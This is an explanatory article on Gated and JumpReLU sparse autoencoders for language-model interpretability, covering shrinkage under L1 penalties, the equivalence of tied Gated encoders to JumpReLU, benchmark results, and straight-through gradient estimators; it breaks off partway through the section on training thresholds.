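# Gated and JumpReLU sparse autoencoders: separating whether a feature is present from how strong it is

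## Why does a ReLU sparse autoencoder misjudge the size of what it detects?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It takes the list of numbers computed at one point in a language model and rebuilds that list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's outputs by the computation inside it, use SAEs because many of the dictionary's directions correspond to something a person can name, such as text written in Arabic.

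The standard SAE has a known tendency to underestimate a feature's strength, even when it finds the right direction. Two variants from 2024, the Gated SAE and the JumpReLU SAE, were developed to fix this by separating whether a feature is present from how strong it is. The need for this separation comes from what the standard SAE computes and what its training penalises.

### From activation to reconstruction

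A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector for each token from layer to layer. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer adds to it the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. These vectors are all activations, and researchers have trained SAEs on all of them.

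Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to a range of unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model represents far more concepts than its activation has dimensions, each with its own direction, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. This works because only a few concepts are present on any one token, so overlapping directions interfere little.

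If that picture is roughly right, we should be able to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. We use "feature" to mean a property of this kind that the model represents, and "latent" to mean a hidden unit of the SAE. A latent may or may not capture a feature.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard SAE, which they take largely from Bricken and colleagues' work of 2023, as an encoder and a decoder:

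f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation. Each row of the matrix W_enc is one latent's encoder direction. Multiplying that row by the centred activation and adding a bias gives the latent's pre-activation. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result, f(x), is a long list of latent activations, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each latent activation by that latent's decoder direction (a column of W_dec), sums the results and adds back the centring term b_dec. The standard SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on Google's Gemma-7B model had 196,608 latents, and in a typical run a few dozen of them fired on a given token.

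Training minimises a loss with two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

A ReLU sparse autoencoder's training loss has two terms. The first is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all latent activations times a coefficient λ, which is meant to keep most latents at zero. Ideally, the penalty would be on the number of active latents, but that number changes only in whole steps, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The sum of the activations also falls when latents switch off, and it does have a slope.

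Halving every encoder output and doubling every decoder column halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. The usual way to prevent this is to hold each decoder column at length one during training. A later variant drops that constraint and multiplies each latent's activation by the length of its decoder column inside the penalty, so this rescaling no longer lowers the penalty.

### How researchers score an SAE

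The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Fidelity can be measured by squared error, but people mostly care whether the reconstruction preserves what the language model was using. To test this, they run the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the true activation and measure how much the cross-entropy loss rises. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and the rise is called the delta loss. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, uses delta loss as its main measure of fidelity.

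The earlier Gated paper used a related number, loss recovered, which compares the damage with what happens when zeros replace the activation altogether:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Loss recovered is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for an SAE that always outputs zeros. It is fine for comparing two SAEs at the same site but poor for much else, and it can mislead when comparing different places in a model. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' results for Gemma-7B, one standard SAE on the residual stream after layer 20 recovered 95.7% of the loss, and another on the MLP output at the same layer recovered 84.1%. Yet the first raised the model's loss from 2.54 to 3.27, while the second raised it by only 0.02. The percentages are measured against different baselines, since zeroing the residual stream raises the loss to 19.6 and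 zeroing one MLP output barely raises it. At one attention site, an SAE with an L0 of 0.0 scored 121%, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch between their text and Gemma's own training data.

There is a trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, since more active latents nearly always improve reconstruction. We therefore can't judge a method well from the sparsity and fidelity of a single SAE. Researchers train a series of SAEs at different values of λ and plot fidelity against L0. The curve through the best of them is the method's sparsity–fidelity frontier. One method beats another if its curve has better fidelity at every L0.

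Sparse autoencoders can also have dead latents, which almost never fire and so waste their place in the dictionary. *Jumping Ahead* defines a latent as dead if it fires on fewer than one token in ten million. A common fix is resampling, which reinitialises the dead latents from time to time during training.

### The penalty takes a cut

Nothing in these scores shows directly that an SAE gets sizes wrong. The loss function does, and one dimension is enough. Suppose the activation is a single number, equal to 1 whenever a feature is present, and a single latent has to reconstruct it. If the latent's activation is f, the loss on those tokens is

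(1 − f)² + λf

Setting the derivative −2(1 − f) + λ to zero gives f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the loss is lowest at f = 1/2. Perfect reconstruction, at f = 1, has an error of 0 and a penalty of 1. At f = 1/2, the error is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.5, for a lower total of 0.75, so gradient descent moves f toward 1/2. This systematic underestimation of latent activations, caused by a penalty on their size, is called shrinkage. It does not increase sparsity, since the latent is active either way.

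If the feature has strength g instead of 1, the same algebra gives f = g − λ/2. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every activation, so weak features lose the largest share. With λ = 1, a strength of 10 comes out as 9.5, a strength of 1 as 0.5, and anything below 0.5 as 0. Wright and Sharkey (2024) worked this out in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* and noted a parallel with the Lasso (Least Absolute Shrinkage and Selection Operator), a form of regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients. Statisticians have long known that the Lasso selects a sparse set of variables but also understates their coefficients, and one of their remedies is to refit the selected variables without the penalty.

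Wright and Sharkey tested for this effect in Pythia-70m, a very small language model. They trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on the residual stream at each layer and compared the length of each reconstruction with that of the original activation. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions averaged between 84% and 89% of the original length. They then applied the statisticians' remedy. They froze the encoder, gave each latent an adjustable scale factor, and trained the scale factors and the decoder without the penalty. The same latents stayed active, but the squared error fell by about 9%. The change also closed about 24% of the gap in perplexity (a measure of prediction error derived from the cross-entropy loss) between the original model and the model running on reconstructions. The scale factors alone closed about 16% of the gap.

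The derivation explains why the repair scaled up weak latents, but not why the scaling in their data also varied with how often a latent fired. In the one-dimensional case, a feature's frequency does not affect shrinkage, because the penalty and the error both apply only when the feature occurs. Yet the learned scaling correlated with the logarithm of a latent's firing frequency at 0.79, more closely than with the logarithm of its strength (−0.71).

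### Measuring the bias

Comparing lengths overstates shrinkage a little, because an SAE that misses part of an activation will produce a shorter vector even if everything it does return has the right size. After Wright and Sharkey's repair, reconstructions in the first five layers were still only 92% to 98% as long as the original activations, and missing features may well account for much of the remaining gap.

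Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a cleaner number, the relative reconstruction bias γ. They ask by what single factor one should divide all of an SAE's reconstructions to bring the squared error to its minimum, and γ is that factor. It works out as

γ = E[‖x̂‖²] / E[x̂ · x]

where E stands for the average over many activations. An SAE with γ = 1 is unbiased, since no overall rescaling would improve it, however imperfect it may be in other ways. A γ below 1 means shrinkage. In the one-dimensional example with λ = 1, x̂ is 1/2 and x is 1, so γ is 0.25 divided by 0.5, which is 1/2, as it should be.

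On Gemma-7B, the standard SAEs have a γ well below 1. It ranged from 0.72 to 0.89 in the runs where at least 90% of latents stayed alive. As expected, γ falls as λ rises. For the attention output at layer 20, the most heavily penalised SAE had an L0 of about 11 and a γ of 0.715, so its reconstructions had to be multiplied by 1.4 to correct their size. The most lightly penalised SAE had an L0 of 330 and a γ of 0.895. Shrinkage is therefore worst in the sparsest SAEs, which is a problem because an SAE is useful to a human reader when its list of active latents is short.

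The effect varies a lot by site. On the residual stream at layer 4 of Pythia-2.8B, a larger model from the same family as the one Wright and Sharkey used, γ was between 0.97 and 0.98, so there was very little shrinkage. Many of the Gemma-7B runs had γ above 1, with one as high as 2.18. In nearly all of those runs, most of the latents were dead, so they are probably failed training runs rather than evidence against shrinkage.

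### One threshold, two jobs

The activation function causes a second problem, which would remain even with a gentler penalty.

When a feature is absent, its latent's pre-activation is rarely exactly zero, because many other features are active on the same token and their directions overlap slightly with the latent's encoder direction. These overlaps add up to noise. Neel Nanda's appendix to the Gated paper gives a toy example with one feature and one fixed encoder direction. When the feature is off, the activation's projection onto that direction is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When it is on, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The feature is on half the time.

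A ReLU latent can multiply that projection by a factor m and, through its bias, shift the threshold t above which it fires. Its output is m(a − t) when the projection a exceeds t, and zero otherwise. The problem is that t determines both whether the latent fires and the point from which size is measured.

If t is 0, the sizes are right, so a projection of 2 gives an output of 2. But the noise is above zero half the time, so the latent also fires in half the cases where the feature is absent. These false positives are mostly small, so they add little to the L1 penalty, but each one adds as much to L0 as a large activation does. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspect that this is why the low end of a latent's activation range is often noisy and hard to interpret, even when its strongest activations all share a clear meaning.

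Raising t to 1 improves detection a lot. The latent fires on 16% of the off cases and misses only 2% of the on cases. But the sizes are now wrong, because the output is the projection's distance above 1, so a projection of 2 gives an output of 1.

Setting m to 2 brings the average back to about 2 but doubles the spread, so a projection of 1.5 comes out as 1 and a projection of 2.5 comes out as 3. Over the on cases, ignoring the few that fall below the threshold, this rescaling reduces the mean squared error against the true projection from 1 to 0.25. The best factor is about 1.8, which still leaves an error of 0.2. No value of m eliminates the error, because multiplying by a constant cannot undo a subtraction.

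The toy model's creators offer it for intuition and say they never tested it empirically. Some of its simplifications make the ReLU look better than it would with real features. Real features are far rarer than the toy feature, which is present on half of tokens. If the toy feature were present on only 1% of tokens, a threshold of 1 would give about sixteen false alarms for every correct detection. The threshold would have to be higher, so a ReLU would subtract more.

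The toy model also assumes that a feature's exact size matters, which may overstate the problem. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspect that most features are close to binary ("is this about basketball"), with the size of the activation representing something like the model's confidence. If the size carried no information, rounding every latent to on or off would remove the problem. They think that reconstructing the precise value does matter, but they call the question open.

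### The JumpReLU

The way out is to give the starting point and the origin separate numbers. The JumpReLU activation function does this in the simplest manner available:

JumpReLU_θ(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

A JumpReLU outputs zero below its threshold θ and the unchanged input above it, so its output jumps from 0 to θ at the threshold. In the toy case, a JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 fires on the same 16% of off cases and misses the same 2% of on cases as the ReLU. But when the feature is on, the JumpReLU returns about 2, with the original spread.

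A JumpReLU makes larger errors when noise gets past the threshold. It passes the whole value through, so an average false alarm comes out at about 1.5, where the unscaled ReLU would have returned about 0.5. This makes the placement of the threshold more important.

Each latent in a JumpReLU SAE has its own threshold θ, learned during training. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan et al.) presents this as a small change to the standard design that adds one number per latent and leaves everything else in place. A Gated SAE uses one part of the encoder for detection and another for size, but in the form its inventors recommend, it also computes a JumpReLU. Other designs separate the two jobs without an explicit threshold. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the K largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it also avoids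 shrinkage, since nothing in it pushes activations down.

The function is older than its use in language models. Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014), in *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features*, asked why the hidden units of image autoencoders kept learning strongly negative biases. Their answer is very close to the one above. A hidden unit has to select which inputs it responds to and also supply the coefficient for the reconstruction, and a negative bias helps with selection but makes the coefficient less accurate. They proposed a function called TRec (truncated rectified), which returns the input if it exceeds a threshold θ and zero otherwise. They fixed θ at 1.0 for all units in most of their experiments, trained without a sparsity penalty, and removed the threshold after training.

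Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019) introduced the name in *JumpReLU*, but for a different purpose. They replaced each ReLU in already trained image classifiers with a JumpReLU to protect them against adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations chosen to fool the network. The small signals caused by these alterations would fall below the threshold and be set to zero. In one test, on a network already trained to resist such attacks, the change raised accuracy under attack from 60% to 70%. They tuned a single threshold for the whole network by hand.

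Neither of the earlier groups learned its thresholds by gradient descent, but an SAE with a hundred thousand latents, each with its own noise level, almost has to.

### Charging for presence instead of size

A JumpReLU removes the subtraction that comes from the activation function, but training with an L1 penalty on its outputs would still shrink them. *Jumping Ahead* therefore also replaces the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty, which is λ times the number of active latents. The L0 penalty adds the same amount to the loss for each active latent, whatever the size of its activation.

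The two penalties are easiest to compare on an orthonormal dictionary, where the decoder directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The latents then don't interfere with one another, so the loss splits into a separate problem for each. Let c > 0 be the true amount of a given direction in the activation.

Under the L1 penalty, the latent's share of the loss is (c − f)² + λf. This is smallest at f = c − λ/2, or at f = 0 if c − λ/2 is negative, so every nonzero activation is λ/2 below c.

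Under the L0 penalty, leaving the latent off gives a loss of c², the squared error of omitting it. Turning it on adds a penalty of λ. Shrinking the activation doesn't reduce this penalty, so the best activation is f = c. The latent should therefore fire with activation c when c² exceeds λ, which is a JumpReLU with threshold θ = √λ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive a general condition for the best threshold in *Jumping Ahead*, and it reduces to the same value for an orthonormal dictionary.

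Setting λ = 0.4 for L1 and λ = 0.04 for L0 makes the comparison fair, because both penalties then cut off at 0.2.

| True amount c | Activation under L1 (λ = 0.4) | Activation under L0 (λ = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The same latents are active in both columns. L1 reduces an activation of 1.0 by a fifth and an activation of 0.25 by four fifths, while L0 leaves both unchanged. Signal-processing researchers call the L1 rule soft thresholding and the L0 rule hard thresholding. *AbsTopK* (2025) formalises the link to SAEs by deriving the common activation functions as single steps of an optimisation algorithm under different sparsity penalties. In this derivation, JumpReLU and TopK both come from L0, which the paper proposes as the reason they outperform ReLU.

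That explanation is plausible, but the algebra above assumes orthonormal directions. No practical SAE has these, because its dictionary contains many more directions than the activation has dimensions. Its latents overlap, so the amount of one direction in an activation depends on which others are already in the sum, and the best threshold for a latent depends on which other latents are active. √λ is therefore only a guide to the scale of the thresholds. The L0 penalty also brings back the problem that led people to use L1. A small change in a threshold leaves the number of active latents unchanged on almost every token, so the gradient is zero.

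## How does a Gated sparse autoencoder split detection from size, and what does it gain?

Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the Gated SAE in April 2024, a few months before *Jumping Ahead* replaced the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty. The Gated SAE still uses an L1 penalty, but only on the part of the encoder that determines which latents are active. Another part computes how strong each active latent is, and its output is not penalized.

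### Two paths through one encoder

The encoder computes two numbers for every latent. The gate path gives a pre-activation whose sign determines whether the latent is on. The magnitude path gives the latent's size if it is on.

π_gate(x) = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

f̃(x) = step(π_gate(x)) ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The step function returns 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists latent by latent. A latent with a closed gate therefore outputs zero, whatever its magnitude path computes. The decoder is the same as in a standard SAE.

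A second full encoder matrix would add half again to the SAE's parameters. To avoid this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tie the two matrices together. Each latent's row in W_mag is its row in W_gate multiplied by a positive factor:

w_mag = exp(r_mag) · w_gate

Both paths then measure the activation along the same direction. Compared with a standard SAE, each latent has only two extra parameters, the scale r_mag and a second bias.

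Tying the encoder weights doesn't seem to hurt performance. On GELU-1L, a single-layer language model, SAEs with two independent encoder matrices did slightly worse than tied ones, despite their greater freedom. Tying the paths even more tightly, by removing r_mag so that the two pre-activations could differ only by a constant, also made performance slightly worse.

The tied encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU, and the proof is short. For a single latent, let u = w_gate · (x − b_dec) be the projection of the centred activation onto the latent's direction, and let ρ = exp(r_mag). The gate is open when

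u + b_gate > 0

and the pre-activation on the magnitude path is

z = ρu + b_mag

Rearranging the second line gives u = (z − b_mag)/ρ. Putting this into the gate condition and multiplying by ρ, which is positive and so leaves the direction of the inequality alone, gives

z > b_mag − ρ · b_gate

The latent therefore outputs z when z is above θ = b_mag − exp(r_mag) · b_gate and zero when it is below, which makes it a JumpReLU with threshold θ. If θ is negative, the gate opens while z is still below zero, but the ReLU keeps the output at zero until z is positive, so the latent behaves like an ordinary ReLU latent with no jump.

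Suppose a latent has b_gate = −1.5, ρ = 2 and b_mag = 0.5, so that θ = 0.5 + 3 = 3.5. If an activation has projection u = 2, the gate pre-activation is 0.5, so the gate opens and the latent outputs the magnitude, 2 × 2 + 0.5 = 4.5. The JumpReLU also outputs 4.5, since 4.5 is above 3.5. If u = 1, the gate pre-activation is −0.5, so the gate is closed and the output is zero, although the magnitude path still computes 2.5. The JumpReLU also outputs zero, since 2.5 is below 3.5.

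### Training the gate

A loss made of the reconstruction error plus λ times the L1 norm of the gate's output would not train the gate. The gate outputs only zeros and ones, so this L1 norm is the number of open gates, which is L0. The step function that produces these outputs passes back no useful gradient from either term of the loss. With tied weights, the encoder direction could still learn through the magnitude path, but the gate's bias would stay at its initial value.

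Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a loss with three terms instead:

‖x − x̂(f̃(x))‖² + λ Σ ReLU(π_gate(x)) + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π_gate(x)))‖²

The first term is the reconstruction error of the SAE's actual output, and it trains the decoder and the magnitude path. The second term, the sparsity penalty, applies to the positive part of the gate's pre-activations, before the step function, where there is a usable gradient. The last term is the error on an auxiliary task, in which the decoder reconstructs the activation from these positive pre-activations as though they were latent activations.

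The auxiliary task trains the gate to reconstruct the input, even though the gate's reconstruction isn't needed for its own sake. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues posted the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks asked why the task was there. Co-author Rohin Shah replied that without it, the gate would receive a gradient only from the sparsity penalty, which is easiest to satisfy by closing every gate. The auxiliary task counters this by rewarding open gates that improve the reconstruction.

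Marks also pointed out that the penalty and the auxiliary term together make up the loss of a standard SAE. The gate is in effect a standard encoder, trained in the usual way, and its output is shrunk as usual, but the Gated SAE uses only the sign of that output. Rajamanoharan defended the choice on practical grounds, saying that this kind of training already teaches the encoders of standard SAEs to detect features reasonably well, even though they get the sizes wrong. He added that better auxiliary tasks might well exist.

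The only departure from the standard loss is that the auxiliary term freezes the decoder, so gradients flow through the decoder's weights to the gate but don't change them. Otherwise the decoder would be trained on two sets of latent activations, the correct sizes from the magnitude path and the shrunken ones from the gate, and the L1 penalty would influence the dictionary through the shrunken ones. Unfreezing the decoder made the results worse on GELU-1L, which supports limiting the penalty's influence as much as possible.

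The L1 penalty is therefore still at work in a Gated SAE. Its effect is easy to follow in the one-dimensional case from the previous section. If a feature has strength g and the gate's positive pre-activation is p, the penalty and the auxiliary term add up to

(g − p)² + λp

This is smallest at p = g − λ/2, the same shrunken value as before, but the SAE doesn't output p. The gate opens whenever g is above λ/2, and the magnitude path, which is trained only to reduce the reconstruction error, returns g itself. The penalty therefore sets the threshold without shrinking the features that pass it. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 0.25 comes out as 0.25, where a standard SAE would return 0.05, and a feature of strength 0.15 still comes out as zero.

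In real dictionaries the split is less clean, because tied weights give the penalty some influence on the encoder directions, which the magnitude path shares. Rajamanoharan later said that Gated SAEs "basically approximate JumpReLU SAEs with a L1 loss".

The extra term requires a Gated SAE to run the decoder twice in each training step. A standard SAE needs two large matrix multiplications per step, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. A Gated SAE needs three, which raises the compute per step by 50%. Total training time usually rises by much less, because a lot of it is spent running the language model to produce activations or reading saved ones from disk. Individual runs took between about 7 hours for GELU-1L and 47 hours for the last Gemma-7B layer in the study.

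Rajamanoharan reported that the Gated SAE loss also works with a later change to standard SAE training, which weights the L1 penalty by decoder length, and that this change removes the need to resample dead latents. The decoder then has to be frozen in both the penalty and the auxiliary term or in neither. The frontier was marginally worse than the original's, but the training loop was simpler.

### The benchmarks

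Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents to make the comparison fair on training compute. At most sites, the standard SAE had 196,608 latents and the Gated one had 131,072. They trained both kinds on the MLP neurons of GELU-1L, and on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B. At each site they trained a series of SAEs with different values of λ and evaluated them on more than a million tokens held out from training.

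On GELU-1L and at nearly every site in the two larger models, the Gated SAEs had a better sparsity–fidelity frontier than the standard SAEs. At many sites they needed about half as many active latents for the same loss recovered. In the later conference version of the paper, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues add that the gap is even wider when the standard SAE has the same number of latents as the Gated SAE.

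The residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma-7B shows the size of the effect.

| SAE | L0 | Loss recovered | Delta loss | γ | Latents alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.4 | 91.87% | 1.39 | 0.773 | 92.5% |
| Gated | 10.0 | 96.70% | 0.56 | 1.003 | 96.9% |
| Gated | 12.3 | 97.14% | 0.49 | 0.997 | 97.5% |
| Standard | 27.8 | 97.15% | 0.49 | 0.879 | 88.4% |
| Gated | 28.5 | 98.58% | 0.24 | 1.004 | 98.7% |
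| Standard | 46.4 | 97.95% | 0.35 | 0.874 | 99.9% |
| Gated | 123.4 | 99.58% | 0.07 | 1.010 | 99.7% |
| Standard | 124.8 | 97.69% | 0.39 | 0.997 | 12.3% |

A standard SAE with 27.8 active latents per token recovers 97.15% of the loss, and a Gated SAE recovers the same share with only 12.3. With 28.5 active latents, a Gated SAE recovers 98.58% and adds about half as much to the model's loss as the standard SAE does, 0.24 compared with 0.49.

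Gated SAEs almost eliminate shrinkage, as measured by the reconstruction bias γ. Across the Gemma-7B runs in which at least 90% of latents stayed alive, the Gated SAEs had a γ between 0.98 and 1.02, apart from one very lightly penalised run with an L0 of 801 and a γ of 1.27. None of the standard SAEs reached 0.9. Marks found an error in the first draft's formula for γ, but correcting it hardly changed the results, because the two formulas agree when there is no shrinkage.

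The gap between the last two rows of the table is weak evidence about gating, because only 12.3% of the standard SAE's latents were alive. That left it with about 24,000 working latents, against 131,000 for the Gated SAE. Dead latents affect many of the Gemma-7B comparisons. On the residual stream at layer 6, a Gated SAE with an L0 of 2.2 recovered slightly more of the loss than a standard SAE with an L0 of 18.1, but 83% of the standard SAE's latents were dead, so the eightfold difference in L0 is not a reliable measure of the gain from gating. At layer 27, no standard SAE on the residual stream or the MLP output kept more than about 3% of its latents alive, and the Gated SAEs there lost most of theirs too.

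Some of this may come from tuning. The researchers searched for a good learning rate for the standard SAEs only on GELU-1L. On the two larger models, they scaled the reconstruction error differently for the standard SAEs and trained them at a learning rate of 0.00075 or 0.001, compared with 0.0003 for the Gated SAEs. Arthur Conmy, a lead author, said in the forum discussion that switching between the two higher rates made no noticeable difference to the frontier, but they did not search further. Better-tuned standard SAEs might have done better at the sites where many of their latents died.

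The gain is still large where the standard SAEs trained well. On the residual stream at layer 13, a standard SAE with 98.7% of its latents alive recovered 97.7% of the loss with an L0 of 17.5, while a Gated SAE recovered 98.3% with an L0 of 5.4. On the MLP output at layer 16 of Pythia-2.8B, where nearly all latents were alive in both kinds, both recovered 78.4% of the loss, the standard SAE with an L0 of 79.8 and the Gated SAE with an L0 of 38.3.

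The paper's appendix reports one site among Gemma-7B's MLP outputs and residual streams where Gated SAEs did not outperform standard SAEs. A standard SAE also did better on the attention output at layer 20, where it recovered 95.0% of the loss with an L0 of 148.6, while a Gated SAE recovered 94.7% with an L0 of 178.0. This difference hardly matters in practice, because both SAEs raised the model's loss by less than 0.002.

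Four Gated runs on Gemma-7B have a negative L0, as low as −851.3, which is impossible for an average count. Each used the weakest penalty tried at its site, so a numerical fault at very high L0 is a likely cause, though the researchers give no explanation. These runs don't affect the comparisons above.

### Where the gain comes from

The end of shrinkage probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. On the residual stream at layer 4 of Pythia-2.8B, where standard SAEs have a size error of under 3%, one standard SAE recovers 98.67% of the loss with an L0 of 28.1. A Gated SAE with two thirds as many latents recovers 98.83% with an L0 of 16.2. Correcting such a small size error is unlikely to account for a drop of about twelve active latents per token.

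Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the question directly on GELU-1L. They froze all the weights of trained standard SAEs and learned a new scale and shift for each latent, which changed the size of an active latent but not whether it was active. They called this "baseline + rescale & shift". The result has the same architecture as a Gated SAE, with the old encoder as its gate. It resembles Wright and Sharkey's repair, except that Wright and Sharkey also retrained the decoder.

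The procedure removed the shrinkage and slightly improved the loss recovered, but most of the gap to the Gated SAEs remained, even though both kinds of SAE had the same number of latents in this test. The researchers conclude that a Gated SAE gains mainly by learning better encoder and decoder directions. An L1 penalty distorts these directions as well as the sizes during training, and correcting the sizes afterwards cannot repair the directions.

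Freezing the standard SAE also froze the biases that set when each latent fires, so the remaining gap could come partly from better-placed thresholds as well as from better directions.

A separate experiment tests each SAE's dictionary of decoder directions without its encoder. In place of the encoder, the researchers used a greedy search algorithm called gradient pursuit to choose which directions to combine for each activation. The algorithm adds directions that reduce the remaining reconstruction error until it reaches a set number of them. Finding the best possible combination is computationally intractable for dictionaries of this size, but gradient pursuit is much stronger than an SAE's encoder, which picks all its latents in a single pass. Every dictionary gets the same search, so any difference in the results comes from the directions.

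By this measure, the Gated dictionaries had what the researchers call a small but real advantage at most sparsity levels. But the best standard dictionary, from an SAE trained at an L0 of about 99, was about as good as the best Gated one, from an SAE trained at an L0 of about 20. Dictionaries from lightly penalised SAEs often beat those from heavily penalised ones, even when the search could use only 10 directions per activation.

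One reading is that a strong L1 penalty damages a standard SAE's dictionary, so the SAE can learn good directions only by giving up sparsity. The researchers offer a more mundane possibility, that weak activations inflate a standard SAE's L0, so one with a measured L0 of 99 may effectively be sparser than that.

The gap between an SAE's own reconstructions and those found by gradient pursuit shows how much its encoder could improve. This gap was smaller for Gated SAEs than for standard SAEs, even after the standard SAEs were rescaled. Much of the advantage therefore appears to come from the Gated encoder, which picks latents from a given dictionary more accurately.

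One reason to keep the encoder, even though the search does so much better, is Bricken and colleagues' argument that a search can be too strong. A language model processes its activations with simple operations much like an SAE's encoder, so it probably can't use a feature that only an iterative search can recover. Rajamanoharan and colleagues regard this as an open question. A milder version of the concern applies to their own design, since the step function gives the encoder a discontinuity that the language model lacks. They saw no sign of overfitting on held-out text, but they did not test whether the latents correspond to variables that the model uses in its computation.

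### Could pruning do the same?

The researchers raise an objection to their own benchmarks. Deleting a standard SAE's weak activations after training takes almost no extra work and might close some of the gap.

To match the Gated SAE at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, pruning would have to remove more than half of the active latents from the standard SAE with an L0 of 27.8, without reducing its fidelity. Pruning combined with rescaling might achieve part of this. The paper does not include this experiment, though it would be easy to run because it needs only a cutoff applied to existing SAEs.

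Nobody in the forum discussion addressed the objection directly. The closest exchange began when the commenter jacob_drori asked whether the step function was needed, and proposed multiplying the outputs of a standard encoder by a learned factor for each latent. Shah answered that this was less flexible than the rescale-and-shift procedure, which already failed to capture all the benefits. In his view, the L1 penalty distorts everything it is applied to, so the SAE should take as little as possible from the penalised path, and the step function takes only one bit per latent. This is a good argument against rescaling alone, but it does not rule out pruning, because the rescaled SAEs kept all their weak activations and so had the same L0 as before.

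### Are the latents easier to interpret?

To check whether better reconstruction made the latents harder to understand, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a blinded study in which people rated randomly chosen latents from both kinds of SAE. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. They saw the latents in random order, without knowing which SAE, layer or site each came from, except that a software problem forced them to rate the Gemma-7B attention latents separately. Every rater was either a co-author or a colleague with experience interpreting SAEs.

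The rater looked for an explanation of each latent's behaviour, focusing on the text where it fired most strongly, and then answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable. The researchers scored these answers as 2, 1 and 0, and compared Gated and standard latents that matched in model, layer, site and rater. The Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A one-sided test of whether they were more interpretable gave p = .060, slightly above the usual cutoff of .05. The researchers conclude only that Gated latents are at least comparable to standard ones.

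The average difference came mostly from MLP outputs, where Gated latents scored 0.40 higher (p = .003). On attention outputs and the residual stream, the difference was close to zero. The MLP result would remain significant after correcting for the three sites tested, but the researchers had not predicted it, and it rests on about a third of an already small sample. There was also weak evidence that raters differed in their judgements.

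The theory predicts most clearly that a separate threshold will remove false alarms at the low end of a latent's activation range. The study had little chance of detecting this improvement because the raters mostly judged examples from the high end.

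## How can a JumpReLU threshold be trained when its gradient is zero?

The JumpReLU SAE drops the Gated SAE's L1 penalty and auxiliary task. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead train each threshold by directly penalizing the number of active latents. They need a gradient to do this, but the gradient of that number with respect to each threshold is zero almost everywhere.

### A loss with no slope

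The loss for a single activation x is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ step(πᵢ(x) − θᵢ)

Here πᵢ(x) is the pre-activation of latent i and θᵢ is its threshold, so the sum counts the active latents.

Suppose one token's activation contains 0.25 of one latent's unit-length decoder direction, the latent's pre-activation is also 0.25, and λ = 0.04. Any threshold θ below 0.25 leaves the latent on, with an error of 0 and a penalty of 0.04. Any threshold above 0.25 switches it off, with no penalty and an error of 0.25², or 0.0625. The loss is therefore flat in θ except for a jump from 0.04 to 0.0625 at θ = 0.25. A threshold below 0.25 is better, but the derivative is zero on both sides of the jump, so gradient descent won't move a threshold that starts above 0.25 to below it.

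A larger batch doesn't help. Averaging over 4,096 tokens gives a staircase with more and smaller steps, and every step is still flat.

### Straight-through estimators

The usual workaround is the straight-through estimator (STE), which predates language-model SAEs. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) described it in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*. They wanted neurons that output exactly 0 or 1, so that a network could switch off large parts of its computation, but the derivative of such a neuron is zero almost everywhere and infinite at the threshold. The STE, one of four remedies they compared, copies the gradient at the neuron's output back to its input, as if the step were not there. If raising the output by one unit would lower the loss by 3, training proceeds as if raising the input by one unit would do the same.

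Researchers now use the name "straight-through estimator" (STE) for any substitute derivative of this kind. The network still computes the true step function in the forward pass, which turns inputs into outputs, and uses the substitute only in the backward pass, which computes the gradient of the loss for each parameter. STEs are common in training networks with low-precision weights, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the learning rule of the Perceptron, a simple network from 1958, also amounts to one.

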